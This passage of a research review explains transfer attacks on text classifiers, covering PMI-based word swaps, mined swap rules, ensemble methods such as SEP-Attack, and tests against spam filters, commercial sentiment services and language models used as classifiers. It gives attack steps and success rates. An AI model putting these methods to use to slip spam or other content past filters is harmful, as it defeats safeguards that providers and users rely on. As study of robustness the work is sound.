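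A base rate like that of Yuan and colleagues, measured on a twin of the source, would have helped, as would trying random phrases on the target. Without the random phrases, nobody can tell how much of the IMDB classifier's drop of 18 to 29 points any odd opening would have caused. The attack phrases also aren't neutral. "Accident", "forced" and "shut down" weren't on the list of banned sentiment words, but they sound gloomy, and a sentiment classifier trained on almost any reviews might react to them.

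Even if the result is correct, it covers only two sets of English film reviews. It provides little evidence about whether a trigger would transfer from film reviews to restaurant reviews, and even less about whether one would transfer to spam filters.

### Triggers made from a single example

The search described above needs batches of labelled text from the target's task. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) replaces the batches with one example, which the attacker can write. The gradient from a single text is unreliable, so the method averages the gradients from ten variants of the text's embedding. The variants are made either by adding a little random noise to the embedding or by taking evenly spaced points on a straight line from zero to the embedding.

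In most of the tests, the better of the two versions succeeded at least half as often as the full search with data. On SST, it changed the predictions of an LSTM without pretrained embeddings for 53% of reviews, the same as the full search. But it never fooled a similar CNN trained on Yelp reviews, which the full search fooled every time.

The attack is called data-free, but it still needs the model's gradients. It helps someone who has downloaded a classifier without its training set, but it isn't enough on its own to get past a remote filter. The transfer tests keep the dataset fixed, so they don't show whether a trigger would work on a model trained on other reviews.

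Two models trained on different reviews may still have data in common, because many classifiers start from embeddings that someone else pretrained on a large body of text. Li, Liu and colleagues made triggers on a Yelp LSTM with FastText embeddings and compared them with triggers made directly on each target model. On a CNN with the same embeddings, the transferred triggers were 80% as effective as the direct ones. On three models with GloVe embeddings, the figures were 20%, 5% and 0%. But on SST, transferred triggers were at least 70% as effective on every GloVe model.

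### A source model built from fifty texts

An attacker may not know which labels the target uses. One emotion classifier may choose between "joy" and "sadness", another may assign several labels at once, and a language model may answer "happy" even if that wasn't a listed option. A source model trained on a standard dataset has a fixed list of labels, which may not match the target's.

In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by grouping the labels. They send 50 texts to the target, record its answers, and use a pretrained model to convert each text and its labels into numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into three groups, which might correspond roughly to positive, neutral and negative. They then train the source model to predict the group. To alter a text, the attack finds the group whose average is farthest from it and swaps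 in synonyms that raise that group's probability. It stops when the source model's prediction changes or the text differs too much from the original.

The attack queries the target in advance with 50 texts from the material to be attacked. *No Query, No Access* (2025) proposes a related attack that uses only the texts.

Wang and colleagues used tweets and film reviews to test three classifiers trained on GoEmotions, a set of comments with many emotion labels. With one attempt per text, the attack removed 29% to 53% of the labels the target had originally given. The best of five attempts removed 43% to 76%. On GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, one attempt changed the answer for 32% to 51% of texts.

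These rates are generous. On the film reviews, the language models chose from five grades, and a move from "positive" to "very positive" counts as a success. Any answer outside the list also counts, even if it means the same thing.

When Wang and colleagues replaced their source model with others trained on GoEmotions, the same dataset as the targets, the share of labels removed fell by 26 points on average. It should have risen if matching the training data were the key to transfer. The original source can hardly have learned much from its own training, which was only six updates (three passes over 50 texts in batches of 32). It more likely did better because it led to heavier editing. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, its texts averaged 0.97, and the texts made without it scored about 0.01 higher. Wang and colleagues call this difference modest, but by their own measure the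 texts made with the original source were changed about 50% more.

### From one spam collection to another

Na and colleagues ran the most important test for email, using two public collections, Enron and SpamAssassin. To attack a filter trained on one collection, they trained the source model on the other. They never queried the target and allowed only one attempt per message.

The source model is GPT-2 with one extra layer of about 1,000 parameters that is trained to recognise spam. The targets are BERT classifiers. The attack keeps the first half of a message and has GPT-2 write a new second half. Before each new word, gradients from the source model steer GPT-2 towards text that the source model would mislabel.

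| Target's training data | Source's training data | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin | Enron | 98.4% | 5.1% |
| Enron | SpamAssassin | 99.6% | 0.7% |

Both the architecture and the data differ here, so we can't attribute the low rates to the data alone. Some successes may also be messages that stopped being spam when half their text changed. The Enron training set is almost eight times larger, which gives at least two possible causes for the gap between the two rows: in the second row, the target was the better-trained model, and the attacker practised on the smaller collection.

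The same attack also worked on classifiers that detect sensitive company information, succeeding on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts even though the source and target were again trained on separate datasets. Those texts average 22 and 29 words, while emails in the spam collections average about 310. Keeping half of an email that long leaves about 150 words of the original spam.

Na and colleagues report that the synonym attacks TextFooler and PWWS never succeeded against either spam filter. This result is not evidence about transfer, because they ran the attacks directly on the target. They also limited each attack to ten queries, while TextFooler needs about 300 just to rank the words of an average message.

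In a test that was fairer to these attacks, Na and colleagues let them run on a BERT source model for as long as they needed, then tried the resulting texts on a CNN trained from scratch on different data. With SpamAssassin as the CNN's dataset, 4.9% of TextFooler's texts fooled it, compared with 17.7% for BERT-Attack, which uses BERT to suggest replacement words, and 23.5% for the half-rewritten messages. The last figure is more than four times that method's success rate against the BERT filter, so a spammer's chances with the same method depend heavily on which model the provider runs.

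## Why do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Models trained on similar data come to depend on the same words to predict a label. If an attacker replaces those words with synonyms that the training data did not link to that label, all the models lose the evidence they relied on.

The simplest case is a filter that adds up one weight per word and blocks any message scoring above 1.5. The table shows three such filters. A and B learned from different samples of ordinary mail, and D learned from mail in which "award" was common in spam.

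| | Filter A | Filter B | Filter D |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| prize | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| claim | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| complimentary | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| award | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| **"Claim free prize"** | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| **"Claim complimentary award"** | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

An attacker with access only to filter A can see that "free" and "prize" contribute most of the score, and replace them with "complimentary" and "award". The new message passes filter A with a score of 1.2. It also passes filter B, which the attacker has never accessed, because B learned much the same weights as A. On filter D, the score falls only from 2.8 to 2.5, and the filter still blocks the message.

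All three filters work the same way, so only the training mail can explain the difference. Readers take "award" to mean roughly the same as "prize", but the training mail for A and B included too little spam containing "award" for them to learn that.

### Measuring the bias in the data

Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, measures how much more often a word occurs with a label than chance predicts:

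PMI(w, z) = log₂ [ p(w, z) / (p(w) · p(z)) ]

Here p(w, z) is the share of training texts that contain the word w and have the label z, p(w) is the share that contain w, and p(z) is the share that have the label z. A PMI of zero means that the word and the label are unrelated.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 messages are spam and 100 messages contain "prize". By chance, we would expect 40 of those 100 to be spam. If 80 are spam, the ratio of actual to expected messages is 2, and the PMI with spam is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, which is 1. The other 20 are legitimate, compared with an expected 60, so the PMI with legitimate mail is about −1.6. If "award" occurs in ten messages and four are spam, its PMI with both labels is zero because the counts match those expected by chance.

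Yuan and colleagues used PMI to score word swaps. With two labels, the score for replacing w by ŵ in a text with label z is:

h = [PMI(w, z) − PMI(ŵ, z)] + [PMI(ŵ, z′) − PMI(w, z′)]

where z′ is the other label. Replacing "prize" with "award" in spam scores (1 − 0) + (0 + 1.6) = 2.6. But if nine of the ten messages with "award" had been spam, as they might be in filter D's mail, the score would be −1.2, and the swap would make the message look more like spam.

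### A list of swaps that works on most models

Yuan and colleagues also mined swaps from trained networks. They took an ensemble of six models, averaged the models' scores and followed three steps:

1. Try every allowed synonym for every word in every training text.
2. Add up how far each swap lowers the score for the correct label and raises the scores for the others.
3. Average the result over all the texts with that label in which the swap is possible.

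The result is a long list of rules of the form "in a positive review, replace this word with that one". To attack a new text, the program applies the highest-scoring rules first, without querying the target model, and stops when it has changed 30% of the words.

The next table gives the share of texts that fooled the targets, in percent.

| Attack | Queries per text | News, all 63 models | News, BERT | Reviews, all 63 models | Reviews, BERT |
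|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 0 | 69.0 | 33.0 | 87.7 | 58.3 |
| Rules from PMI alone | 0 | 39.6 | 19.7 | 79.0 | 45.1 |
| PWWS | 176 (news), 98 (reviews) | 69.1 | 33.2 | 92.0 | 78.5 |

The mined rules matched PWWS on AG News and came within five points of it on MR, although PWWS searched for new swaps for every text and every model. Against the LSTM on AG News, they did better than PWWS, 75.9% to 64.1%. Yuan and colleagues then repeated the process on SNLI sentence pairs and attacked three models that had not been used in the mining. The rules fooled these models on 68% to 74% of pairs, within two points of TextFooler, which needed about 24 queries per pair.

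A fixed list could not do this if the models shared no weaknesses. The comparison makes the rules look slightly better than they are, because PWWS stops as soon as the label flips, while the rules keep changing words up to the limit.

The PMI rules are the more direct evidence about the data, because computing them requires no network. They were 90% as successful as the mined rules on MR and 57% as successful on AG News. So simple word counts account for most of the models' shared mistakes on short film reviews, but much of the shared weakness on news must come from something that single-word counts miss. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the networks' scores also reflect the context of each swap and the characteristics of the networks.

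The gap may overstate how much the networks contribute, because PMI is unreliable for rare words. A word that occurs once, in a positive review, gets the same PMI with "positive" as a word that occurs in fifty positive reviews and no negative ones. A statistic that handles rare words better might narrow the gap. On the other hand, some of the 79.0% on MR probably comes from heavy editing alone. Random swaps lowered accuracy somewhat on MR in the TextFooler experiments, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a random-swap control for their rules.

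Some of the rules look like chance patterns in the sample. In MR, "toilet" goes with negative reviews and "bathroom" with positive ones, and "web" and "network" are split the same way. Other rules, such as replacing "average" with "mediocre", arguably change what the review says.

In the headline about storage, a word's associations did more damage than unfamiliarity. Replacing "Storage" with "depot" lowered one word-based model's log probability for the correct label by 2.12, while each of the five rare synonyms lowered it by 0.58. "Depot" affected most of the word-based models more than any other substitute did, perhaps because the retailer Home Depot is often mentioned in business news.

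### Accidents and real patterns

*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) explains why there are so many words like "toilet" and "bathroom". If a word unrelated to spam occurs ten times in a training set split evenly between spam and legitimate mail, there is about a 17% chance that at least seven of those occurrences will be in legitimate mail. Among 20,000 such words, about 3,400 would lean that way by chance, and a filter would learn to treat them as signs of legitimate mail.

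Their general result is a lower bound on the expected number of misleading words:

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), where σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

V is the number of neutral words, D is the number of words in the training set, and p is the highest frequency of any neutral word. The threshold γ sets how strongly a neutral word must be associated with one label to count as misleading, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The bound rises when neutral words are more numerous or rarer, and falls when there is more training data.

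The attack only has to find these words. On Yelp reviews, an LSTM's accuracy was 94.5% after random swaps, almost the same as on unaltered text, but targeted swaps cut it to 33.2%.

The bound concerns words that lean towards a label by chance, but Kuleshov and colleagues point out that some words do so for real reasons. "Awfully" occurs in both "awfully bad" and "awfully great", and spam might for some reason mention dogs more often than cats. This distinction matters for transfer because two models trained on the same data share its chance patterns as well as its real ones, while a model trained on a fresh sample should share only the real ones.

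All 63 of Yuan and colleagues' models learned from the same training set for each task, so the results cannot separate the effect of accidental patterns in the data from the effect of real ones. Attacks transferred less well between models trained on different collections of film reviews. This would be expected if accidental patterns cause some of the shared weakness, but the collections also differ in their real patterns, which could reduce transfer too.

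Some weaknesses seem to persist across datasets. *ReinforceBug* (2021) reports that changes to "click", "attached", "thanks" and "deal" were especially likely to make email classifiers mistake spam for harmless mail, and that such weaknesses carried over to new datasets and other models. These words are common in email, so the shared weaknesses are unlikely to be a coincidence.

Models can also inherit fragile features from the pretrained model they are built on, according to earlier evidence cited by Mamede and colleagues. That would help to explain why adversarial texts transferred so readily between the news classifiers that shared ELMo embeddings, although all the classifiers in that study were also trained on the same labelled news.

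### Predictive but fragile features

Most research on transfer concerns image classification, as Gu and colleagues note, and so do most of the general theories. The best known comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature f as any number computed from the input, scaled to average zero, and write the label y as +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

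E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation δ that the attacker may make:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A feature can be useful for prediction but fragile under attack. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so models learn fragile features along with robust ones. If two models learn the same fragile features, an attack on those features fools both.

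To show that fragile features are real signals, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures slightly until a classifier mislabelled them, then treated the wrong labels as correct. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat". They trained new models on only these pictures and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. On a standard set with ten classes, the new models were right 63.3% of the time when the wrong labels were chosen at random. The models could hardly have learned this from anything a person would notice in the training pictures.

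A second test links the features to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled pictures made with one source network. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the source network's adversarial images. This trend fits the theory's prediction, though it rests on only five architectures.

The idea applies naturally to text. The difference between "toilet" and "bathroom" helps to predict the labels in MR, and an attacker can swap the words without confusing a reader. But the features that Ilyas and colleagues describe also predict the labels of new data, whereas many of the words that Kuleshov and colleagues describe would not. Text models probably rely on both kinds of features. Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes.

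An experiment on text classifiers provides indirect support. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, inserted a narrow layer between BERT and its final classifier. During training, they penalised the layer for keeping information about the input, so that it would keep only what the task needed. On AG News, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 9.1% to 68.6%, while accuracy on unaltered stories fell from 94.5% to 94.2%. BERT had evidently been relying on information it didn't need. But TextFooler attacked each model directly, so the experiment does not show that other models rely on the same information.

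A newer theory, from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions to keep them apart. With three concepts and two dimensions, for example, at least two concepts must overlap, so an attacker can disturb one by changing the other. According to the theory, networks trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer. The supporting experiments use synthetic settings. A related paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), tests toy models and an image network, and says that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted.

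### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

Other explanations are geometric. An image is a list of numbers, so a perturbation moves it in some direction, and the gradient gives the direction that increases the model's error fastest. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) summarises an early explanation, which is that different models learn similar functions, so a direction that increases one model's error tends to increase another's.

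In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues counted the mutually perpendicular directions in which a perturbation causes an error. If an error requires only a fraction α of the gradient's effect, there can be up to 1/α² such directions, provided the input has that many dimensions. For α = 0.15, the limit is 44. On handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 directions that worked against one simple network, and 25 of them also worked against a deeper one. Between two convolutional networks, only about two of 15 directions transferred.

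Attackers can change text in far fewer directions than images. They can adjust a pixel by any amount, but they cannot move "prize" a hundredth of the way towards "award". The closest case in the study is malware detection, where 1,000 yes-or-no features describe each Android app. The researchers flipped up to ten features at a time and found 42 independent sets of changes that fooled the source network, 22 of which transferred. The overlap can therefore occur even when inputs cannot vary continuously. However, the researchers did not check that the altered apps would work, and someone editing a message must also preserve its meaning.

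In the same study, Tramèr and colleagues tested a method closely related to the PMI rules. They took the average input for each class and moved examples along the line from one average to the other, without using any model. On the malware data, this changed fewer than ten features per app and cut accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. For yes-or-no features, the difference between the averages is how much more often each feature occurs in one class than in the other, so counting was again enough to reveal a weakness that different models shared.

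They also measured the distance between the models' decision boundaries, the sets of inputs at which the label changes. In the direction of the attack, a digit was on average 1.64 units from the source network's boundary, and the source and target boundaries were 0.32 units apart. A perturbation of about 2 units would therefore typically cross both boundaries, and the attack allowed perturbations of up to 5 units.

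This result suggests why so many word swaps fail to transfer. TextFooler and PWWS stop as soon as they fool the source model, so they may leave the text barely across its decision boundary. The mined rules keep changing the text after that point, and some of their success may come from moving it further past the boundary.

One experiment on text seems to count against broad overlap in models' mistakes. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained ten LSTM sentiment classifiers with embeddings of different lengths, from 100 to 1,100 numbers per word. Their attack, modelled on TextFooler, cut the attacked model's accuracy on IMDB reviews to between 22% and 33%. On the same altered reviews, the other nine models scored 68% to 86%, compared with 91% to 95% on unaltered reviews. On average, about a quarter of the loss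 in accuracy carried over to the other models, and about half did in a second test on tweets.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the attack works well only when the embedding lengths match. But the only model with a matching length was the attacked model itself. To isolate the effect of length, they needed to test an otherwise identical model trained from a different random start. Their figures also give little sign that length matters. Texts crafted at length 950 left the 900 model at 82% and the 100 model at 79%, so the attack did not work better on the model with the closer length. The experiment is stronger evidence that attacks transfer incompletely between text models than that embedding length is the reason.

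### When models read different units

Two models can be accurate and easy to fool without sharing the same weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with two classifiers that told handwritten 3s from 7s. One was linear, adding up evidence pixel by pixel, and the other could also multiply pairs of pixels. At first, attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then marked two pixels in the centre of every image, with opposite signs on 3s and equal signs on 7s. The linear model could not use this clue, while the other relied on it. Both models remained easy to fool, but an attack on either one no longer worked on the other.

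Differences in tokenisation can have a similar effect. One of the mined rules for positive reviews replaces "flaws" with "flaw". A word-based model treats these as separate vocabulary entries. In MR, the plural is associated with positive reviews and the singular with negative ones, perhaps because critics write "despite its flaws", so the swap replaces a positive signal with a negative one. A character-based model still receives four of the original five letters, so its score is likely to change much less.

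The mismatch works in the other direction too. An attacker practising on a character-based model would choose carefully among rare synonyms for "Storage", but the choice makes no difference to a word-based model that has none of them in its vocabulary. Models that split words into pieces fall in between, because they can often build an unfamiliar word from familiar pieces and so need an "unknown" entry less.

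Yuan and colleagues found low transfer between word-based and character-based models, which fits this account. Kuleshov and colleagues saw the same pattern on Yelp reviews. Transferred texts lowered the target's accuracy by 7 to 14 points between three word-based classifiers, and by 4 to 7 points when the source or target was a character-based network. That network was also much deeper than the others, so tokenisation may not explain the whole difference.

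Low transfer is weak evidence of how a model would fare under direct attack. Mamede and colleagues warn that it may reflect a poor match between the source and target models. When Kuleshov and colleagues attacked the character-based network directly, its accuracy on Yelp fell from 94.9% to 49.8%. On a set of real and fake news articles, it fell to 11.0%, the lowest of the four models they tested.

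## How can an attacker raise the transfer rate without access to the target?

An attacker can raise the transfer rate mainly by crafting the text on several source models at once. A text that fools four different models probably exploits a weakness they share, and the target may have it too. Liu and colleagues used this approach, which they call SEP-Attack, to alter restaurant reviews, and sent up to ten versions of each to Google's sentiment service. For 75% of the reviews, the service mislabeled at least one version.

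### Why one source model is not enough

A search on one source model finds whatever works on that model, including weaknesses that no other model has. Yuan and colleagues call this "overfitting to specific weaknesses of local models".

*A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* gives a small example that starts with a plainly negative text, "possibility of bankruptcy. lack of assurance. Poor stability." Swapping one word for a synonym gave 12 variants, such as one with "hapless stability". Eleven fooled a BERT classifier, one fooled RoBERTa, and none fooled DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. An attacker who had only BERT could not have identified the variant that worked on RoBERTa.

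Most adversarial texts failed to transfer even when both models were trained on the same data. According to *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention* (2023), 41% of the texts crafted on one model fooled the other. In a test on tweets, the figure was 29%.

Haroon, Zaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation*, trace such failures to the features that each model relies on. They reworded documents so that a classifier would attribute them to the wrong author. One classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted evidence, relied most on how often function words such as "by" and "and" occurred. Another, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, had five entirely different top features, including the frequency of the letter "a" and of the digit 1.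 Documents reworded against the SVM fooled it 93.7% of the time and the random forest 1.6% of the time.

Averaging scores across several models makes the search less likely to pick a change that exploits a weakness in only one of them. Suppose one word swap lowers the spam score by 0.50 on filter A but by only 0.05 on filters B, C and D, while another lowers it by 0.25 on all four. An attacker who has only filter A picks the first swap. An attacker who averages all four picks the second, because its average drop is 0.25, compared with about 0.16 for the first. The second swap is also more likely to work on an unknown fifth filter.

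This idea comes from image research. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, combined k networks into one score:

α₁J₁(x′) + α₂J₂(x′) + … + α_kJ_k(x′)

Here J_i(x′) is the probability that network i gives the correct label for the altered image x′, and the weights α add up to one. The attack changes the image until the weighted average of these probabilities is low. The researchers crafted images on four networks and tested them on a fifth. The fifth network labelled 0% to 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% when the images came from a single network. The ensemble attack also needed smaller changes to the images.

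They also mapped the labels that each network gave to slightly altered versions of one picture. One network had a small "hole", a pocket of wrong labels close to the original picture, that the other networks lacked. An attack developed on that network alone could easily end up in the hole and then fail on the other networks.

Haroon and colleagues got a similar benefit with text, using an ensemble that took a majority vote of ten SVMs, each restricted to 30 randomly chosen features. On average over 11 targets, documents reworded against the ensemble succeeded 38.0% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the random forest and 18.3% for the single SVM. Those averages include one target that matched the source. Without it, they are about 35%, 21% and 11%, which increases the ensemble's advantage over the single SVM. The ensemble's documents were less similar to the originals, scoring 0.36 on a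 scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.42 and 0.40 for the other two sources.

### How many models, and which ones?

Each extra model helps less than the one before. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested ensembles of up to 64 image classifiers and fitted this rule:

success rate = α log T + C

T is the number of source models, while α and C are constants that depend mainly on the target and the label the attacker wants. Every doubling of T adds the same amount, so going from one model to two helps as much as going from 32 to 64.

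Each added model requires more computation, because the attacker has to run every candidate through all of them. For images, *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) limits this by using only four models at each step of the attack, but a different four each time from a pool of 20. The transfer rate was 8.5% higher than with existing attacks that used the same amount of computation.

For text, Yuan and colleagues looked for the best small ensemble among their 63 models. There are about 68 million ways to choose six of them, so they used a genetic algorithm. It should not be confused with the genetic attack on texts, which they also used. Here the algorithm evolves sets of models, and the attacker runs it before altering any message:

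1. Start with random sets of m models.
2. Score each set with a fitness function.
3. Merge two high-scoring sets and draw m models at random from the result.
4. Replace at most one model in a set with another from the pool.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of generations.

The fitness function is:

f(S) = average over t in T of { max over s in S, s ≠ t, of [ min over a in A of r(s, t, a) ] }

S is the set of models used to craft the texts, T is the pool of targets, A is a set of attacks, and r(s, t, a) is the share of texts crafted on s with attack a that fool t. Suppose S contains a word-based LSTM and a character-based CNN, and t is another word-based model. Texts crafted on the LSTM fool t 45% of the time with PWWS and 60% with the genetic attack. For texts crafted on the CNN, the rates are 22% and 35%. The minimums are therefore 45% for the LSTM and 22% for the CNN, and the set's score for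 t is the larger of the two, 45%. Adding a second word-based LSTM would barely change that score, but the CNN is useful against character-based targets.

The rates r are already known from tests between pairs of models, so the algorithm can run without attacking an ensemble. However, it scores a set by its best single member for each target and ignores any benefit from combining members.

Once the algorithm had chosen a set of models, Yuan and colleagues averaged the members' raw scores and ran the usual word-swapping attacks on the average. Texts crafted on these ensembles transferred clearly better than texts crafted on single source models. In some cases their transfer rate exceeded the average base rate, which is the rate for texts crafted on a twin of the target. Beyond six members, each added model brought a smaller gain.

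In most cases the algorithm's ensembles also beat those a senior researcher picked by hand, especially when the ensembles were small. The researcher started with a word-based LSTM and a character-based CNN. Evidently no single combination of models is always best. For PWWS attacks on news, the algorithm never chose a purely character-based model, even for an ensemble of seven, perhaps because it always included a model with ELMo embeddings, which use both words and characters. For film reviews under the same attack, every ensemble it chose had a character-based model.

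The comparison somewhat favours the algorithm, because the models used for testing were in the pool it had optimised for. That pool would not include a spam filter the attacker has never seen.

Too much variety among the source models can also reduce transfer. Haroon and colleagues built ensembles with different amounts of disagreement among the members, and attacks made with the ensembles that disagreed most transferred worst. They suspect that this result is specific to their search method, which uses the ensemble's confidence to choose edits. When the members disagree, confidence is low even if the ensemble's answer is right, so it is a poor guide to which edits help.

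An attacker with only one source model can get some of the same benefit by varying the input. Gu and colleagues describe an image attack that randomly resizes and pads the picture at each step, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact pixel positions. The resulting images transfer better but fool the source model slightly less often, as expected if they rely less on its quirks. Text has no equally harmless operation, because any rewording may change the message's meaning.

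### TextFooler against several models

In *Ensemble transfer attack targeting text classification systems*, Kwon and Lee (2022) adapted TextFooler to fool several models at once. They report that 71.6% of their altered film reviews fooled a model they had not used to craft them. Ordinary transfer attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time when crafted on a CNN, 24.3% on an LSTM and 45.0% on BERT.

The method did far worse when Liu and colleagues ran it as a baseline. Against BERT, it succeeded on 19.1% of the short reviews in MR and 37.4% of the longer ones in IMDB. The two papers may have used different targets and limits on editing, so the 71.6% is best compared with the results of Kwon and Lee's own single-model attacks.

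Liu and colleagues blame TextFooler's single pass and its word ranking, which goes out of date as soon as the attack replaces some of the words. SEP-Attack also ranks words by deletion, but it repeats the ranking and undoes unnecessary swaps.

### SEP-Attack step by step

SEP-Attack uses four source models. When the target is BERT, for example, they are ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a CNN. The attacker cannot know which one most resembles the target, so the attack uses four weightings of the ensemble in turn.

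To make the weightings differ, it generates many at random and selects four with a determinantal point process, a technique that recommendation systems use to avoid showing near-duplicates. The technique favours sets with a large determinant, which here measures how much the weightings differ in direction. With two models, the weightings (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01, so the technique is much more likely to choose the first pair.

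Each weighting w defines a confidence margin for a text X with correct label y:

δ(X, y, w) = Σ wₙ · [ Mₙ(X, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of Mₙ(X, y′) ]

Mₙ(X, y) is the probability that source model n gives to label y. The term in brackets is the model's probability for the correct label minus its highest probability for a wrong one. This lead is negative if the model already misclassifies the text. Suppose the four models' leads are 0.9, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. The weights (1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) give a margin of 0.93, and the search will concentrate on the first model. The weights (0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.8) give a margin of 0.14, and the search will concentrate on the last two.

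For each weighting, the attack goes through ten rounds of the following steps:

1. Delete each word in turn to see how much the margin depends on it.
2. Starting with the most important words, replace each with the synonym that lowers the margin most. Continue until the text's distance from the original reaches 0.2.
3. Put original words back one at a time, always choosing the one whose return leaves the margin lowest, until the distance is within the limit of 0.15.

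If the distance is the share of words changed, the attack would replace 20 words in a 100-word review and then restore five. Changing too many words at first makes the attack less dependent on the ranking in step 1. A swap that looked important at the start may add nothing once other words have been swapped, and step 3 removes it.

The four weightings and ten rounds produce up to 40 candidates, from which the attack selects ten. To choose them, it replaces a few of the changed words in each candidate, in turn, with their closest synonyms and averages the margins of the resulting texts. If these neighbours also have low margins, a slightly different model will probably mislabel the candidate too. The candidate's own low margin isn't enough to go on, because it may be the textual equivalent of the hole in the image network.

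### Results on standard classifiers

Liu and colleagues attacked 500 texts from each of four datasets, with ten candidates per text. The table gives the success rates against BERT, in percent. The mined rules are the fixed list of word swaps that Yuan and colleagues extracted from their ensemble. The last column gives the best of six query attacks, each limited to 100 queries per text.

| Texts | SEP-Attack | Mined rules | Kwon and Lee's attack | Best query attack |
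|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 70.2 | 38.0 | 19.1 | 63.1 |
| AG News | 58.8 | 22.4 | 12.7 | 40.5 |
| Yelp (restaurant reviews) | 93.0 | 42.7 | 27.5 | 45.9 |
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 99.1 | 25.9 | 37.4 | 45.4 |

SEP-Attack did best in every row and also led against the LSTM and the CNN. Its advantage was greatest on long texts, probably because a limit proportional to length allows more edits there. With a limit of 15% of the words, an attacker can change about three words in a one-sentence review and more than 30 in an IMDB review.

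The last column suggests that a service that cuts off suspicious users after 100 queries could still be exposed to an attacker who needs only ten. It is not evidence that transfer attacks are stronger than query attacks in general, because 100 queries are too few for TextFooler even to rank the words of a typical IMDB review.

SEP-Attack's rates are for the best of ten attempts, so a single blind attempt would succeed less often. On AG News, where the best-of-ten rate is 58.8%, the rate for one attempt lies between 8.5%, if the ten attempts succeed independently, and 58.8%, if they always succeed or fail together.

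The overshoot in step 2 seems to contribute more than the other new parts of the method. Raising it from 0.175 to 0.2 increased success against BERT by 8.6 points on AG News and 6.3 points on Yelp. Choosing the weightings with the determinant instead of at random added 1.5 points on AG News.

The paper reports two different success rates for the full attack on Yelp. The table that tests the method's parts gives 99.1%, while the main results and both tests of the method's settings give 93.0%. The higher figure is probably a copying error, since 99.1% is the main result for IMDB. If 93.0% is correct, the chosen weightings add 3.3 points on Yelp instead of 9.4.

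The same correction reduces the benefit of checking the neighbours from 6.4 points to 0.3. On AG News the benefit is 0.4 points, or about two stories. The theory behind the step may still be sound, because this is a weak test of it. The number of neighbours is 2% of the text's length, rounded up, so for any text of 50 words or fewer, the "average" margin comes from a single neighbour.

### Commercial services, language models and defended models

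Liu and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial sentiment services, using 100 Yelp reviews. It succeeded on 64.1% of reviews against Alibaba's service and 75.3% against Google's. These tests are closer to a real attack than the others. The success rates were 18 to 29 points lower than against BERT on Yelp, but the attack still succeeded on most reviews.

The samples are small. On Alibaba's service, the best query attack reached 59.8%, only about four reviews behind. The lead on Google's service is much more convincing because the best query attack reached 37.1% there. The mined rules and Kwon and Lee's attack stayed below 20% on both services.

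The next table gives the success rates against three language models that Liu and colleagues used as classifiers, in percent.

| Target | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.7 | 65.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.6 | 72.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.3 | 64.4 |

None of the source models was a large language model, so the attacks transferred to targets that differed widely from the sources in size and training. But all three targets date from 2024 or earlier, and the results don't show how current models would do.

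It is also unclear how much of the effect depends on careful crafting. Random synonym swaps would also change some of a model's answers, so a useful control would have been ten versions of each text with the same number of random swaps. In other cases the new answer may have been reasonable because the swaps changed the text's meaning. In one of the paper's IMDB examples, "good performances" became "adequate performances", and in a news story "organisation" became "organisms".

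Finally, Liu and colleagues attacked two defended versions of BERT. They trained one on adversarial texts from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its edits. The other used SHIELD, which replaces the model's last layer with several alternatives and combines them at random.

| Target | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without a defence | 58.8 | 99.1 |
| BERT trained on HotFlip texts | 33.3 | 85.4 |
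| BERT with SHIELD | 47.1 | 97.9 |

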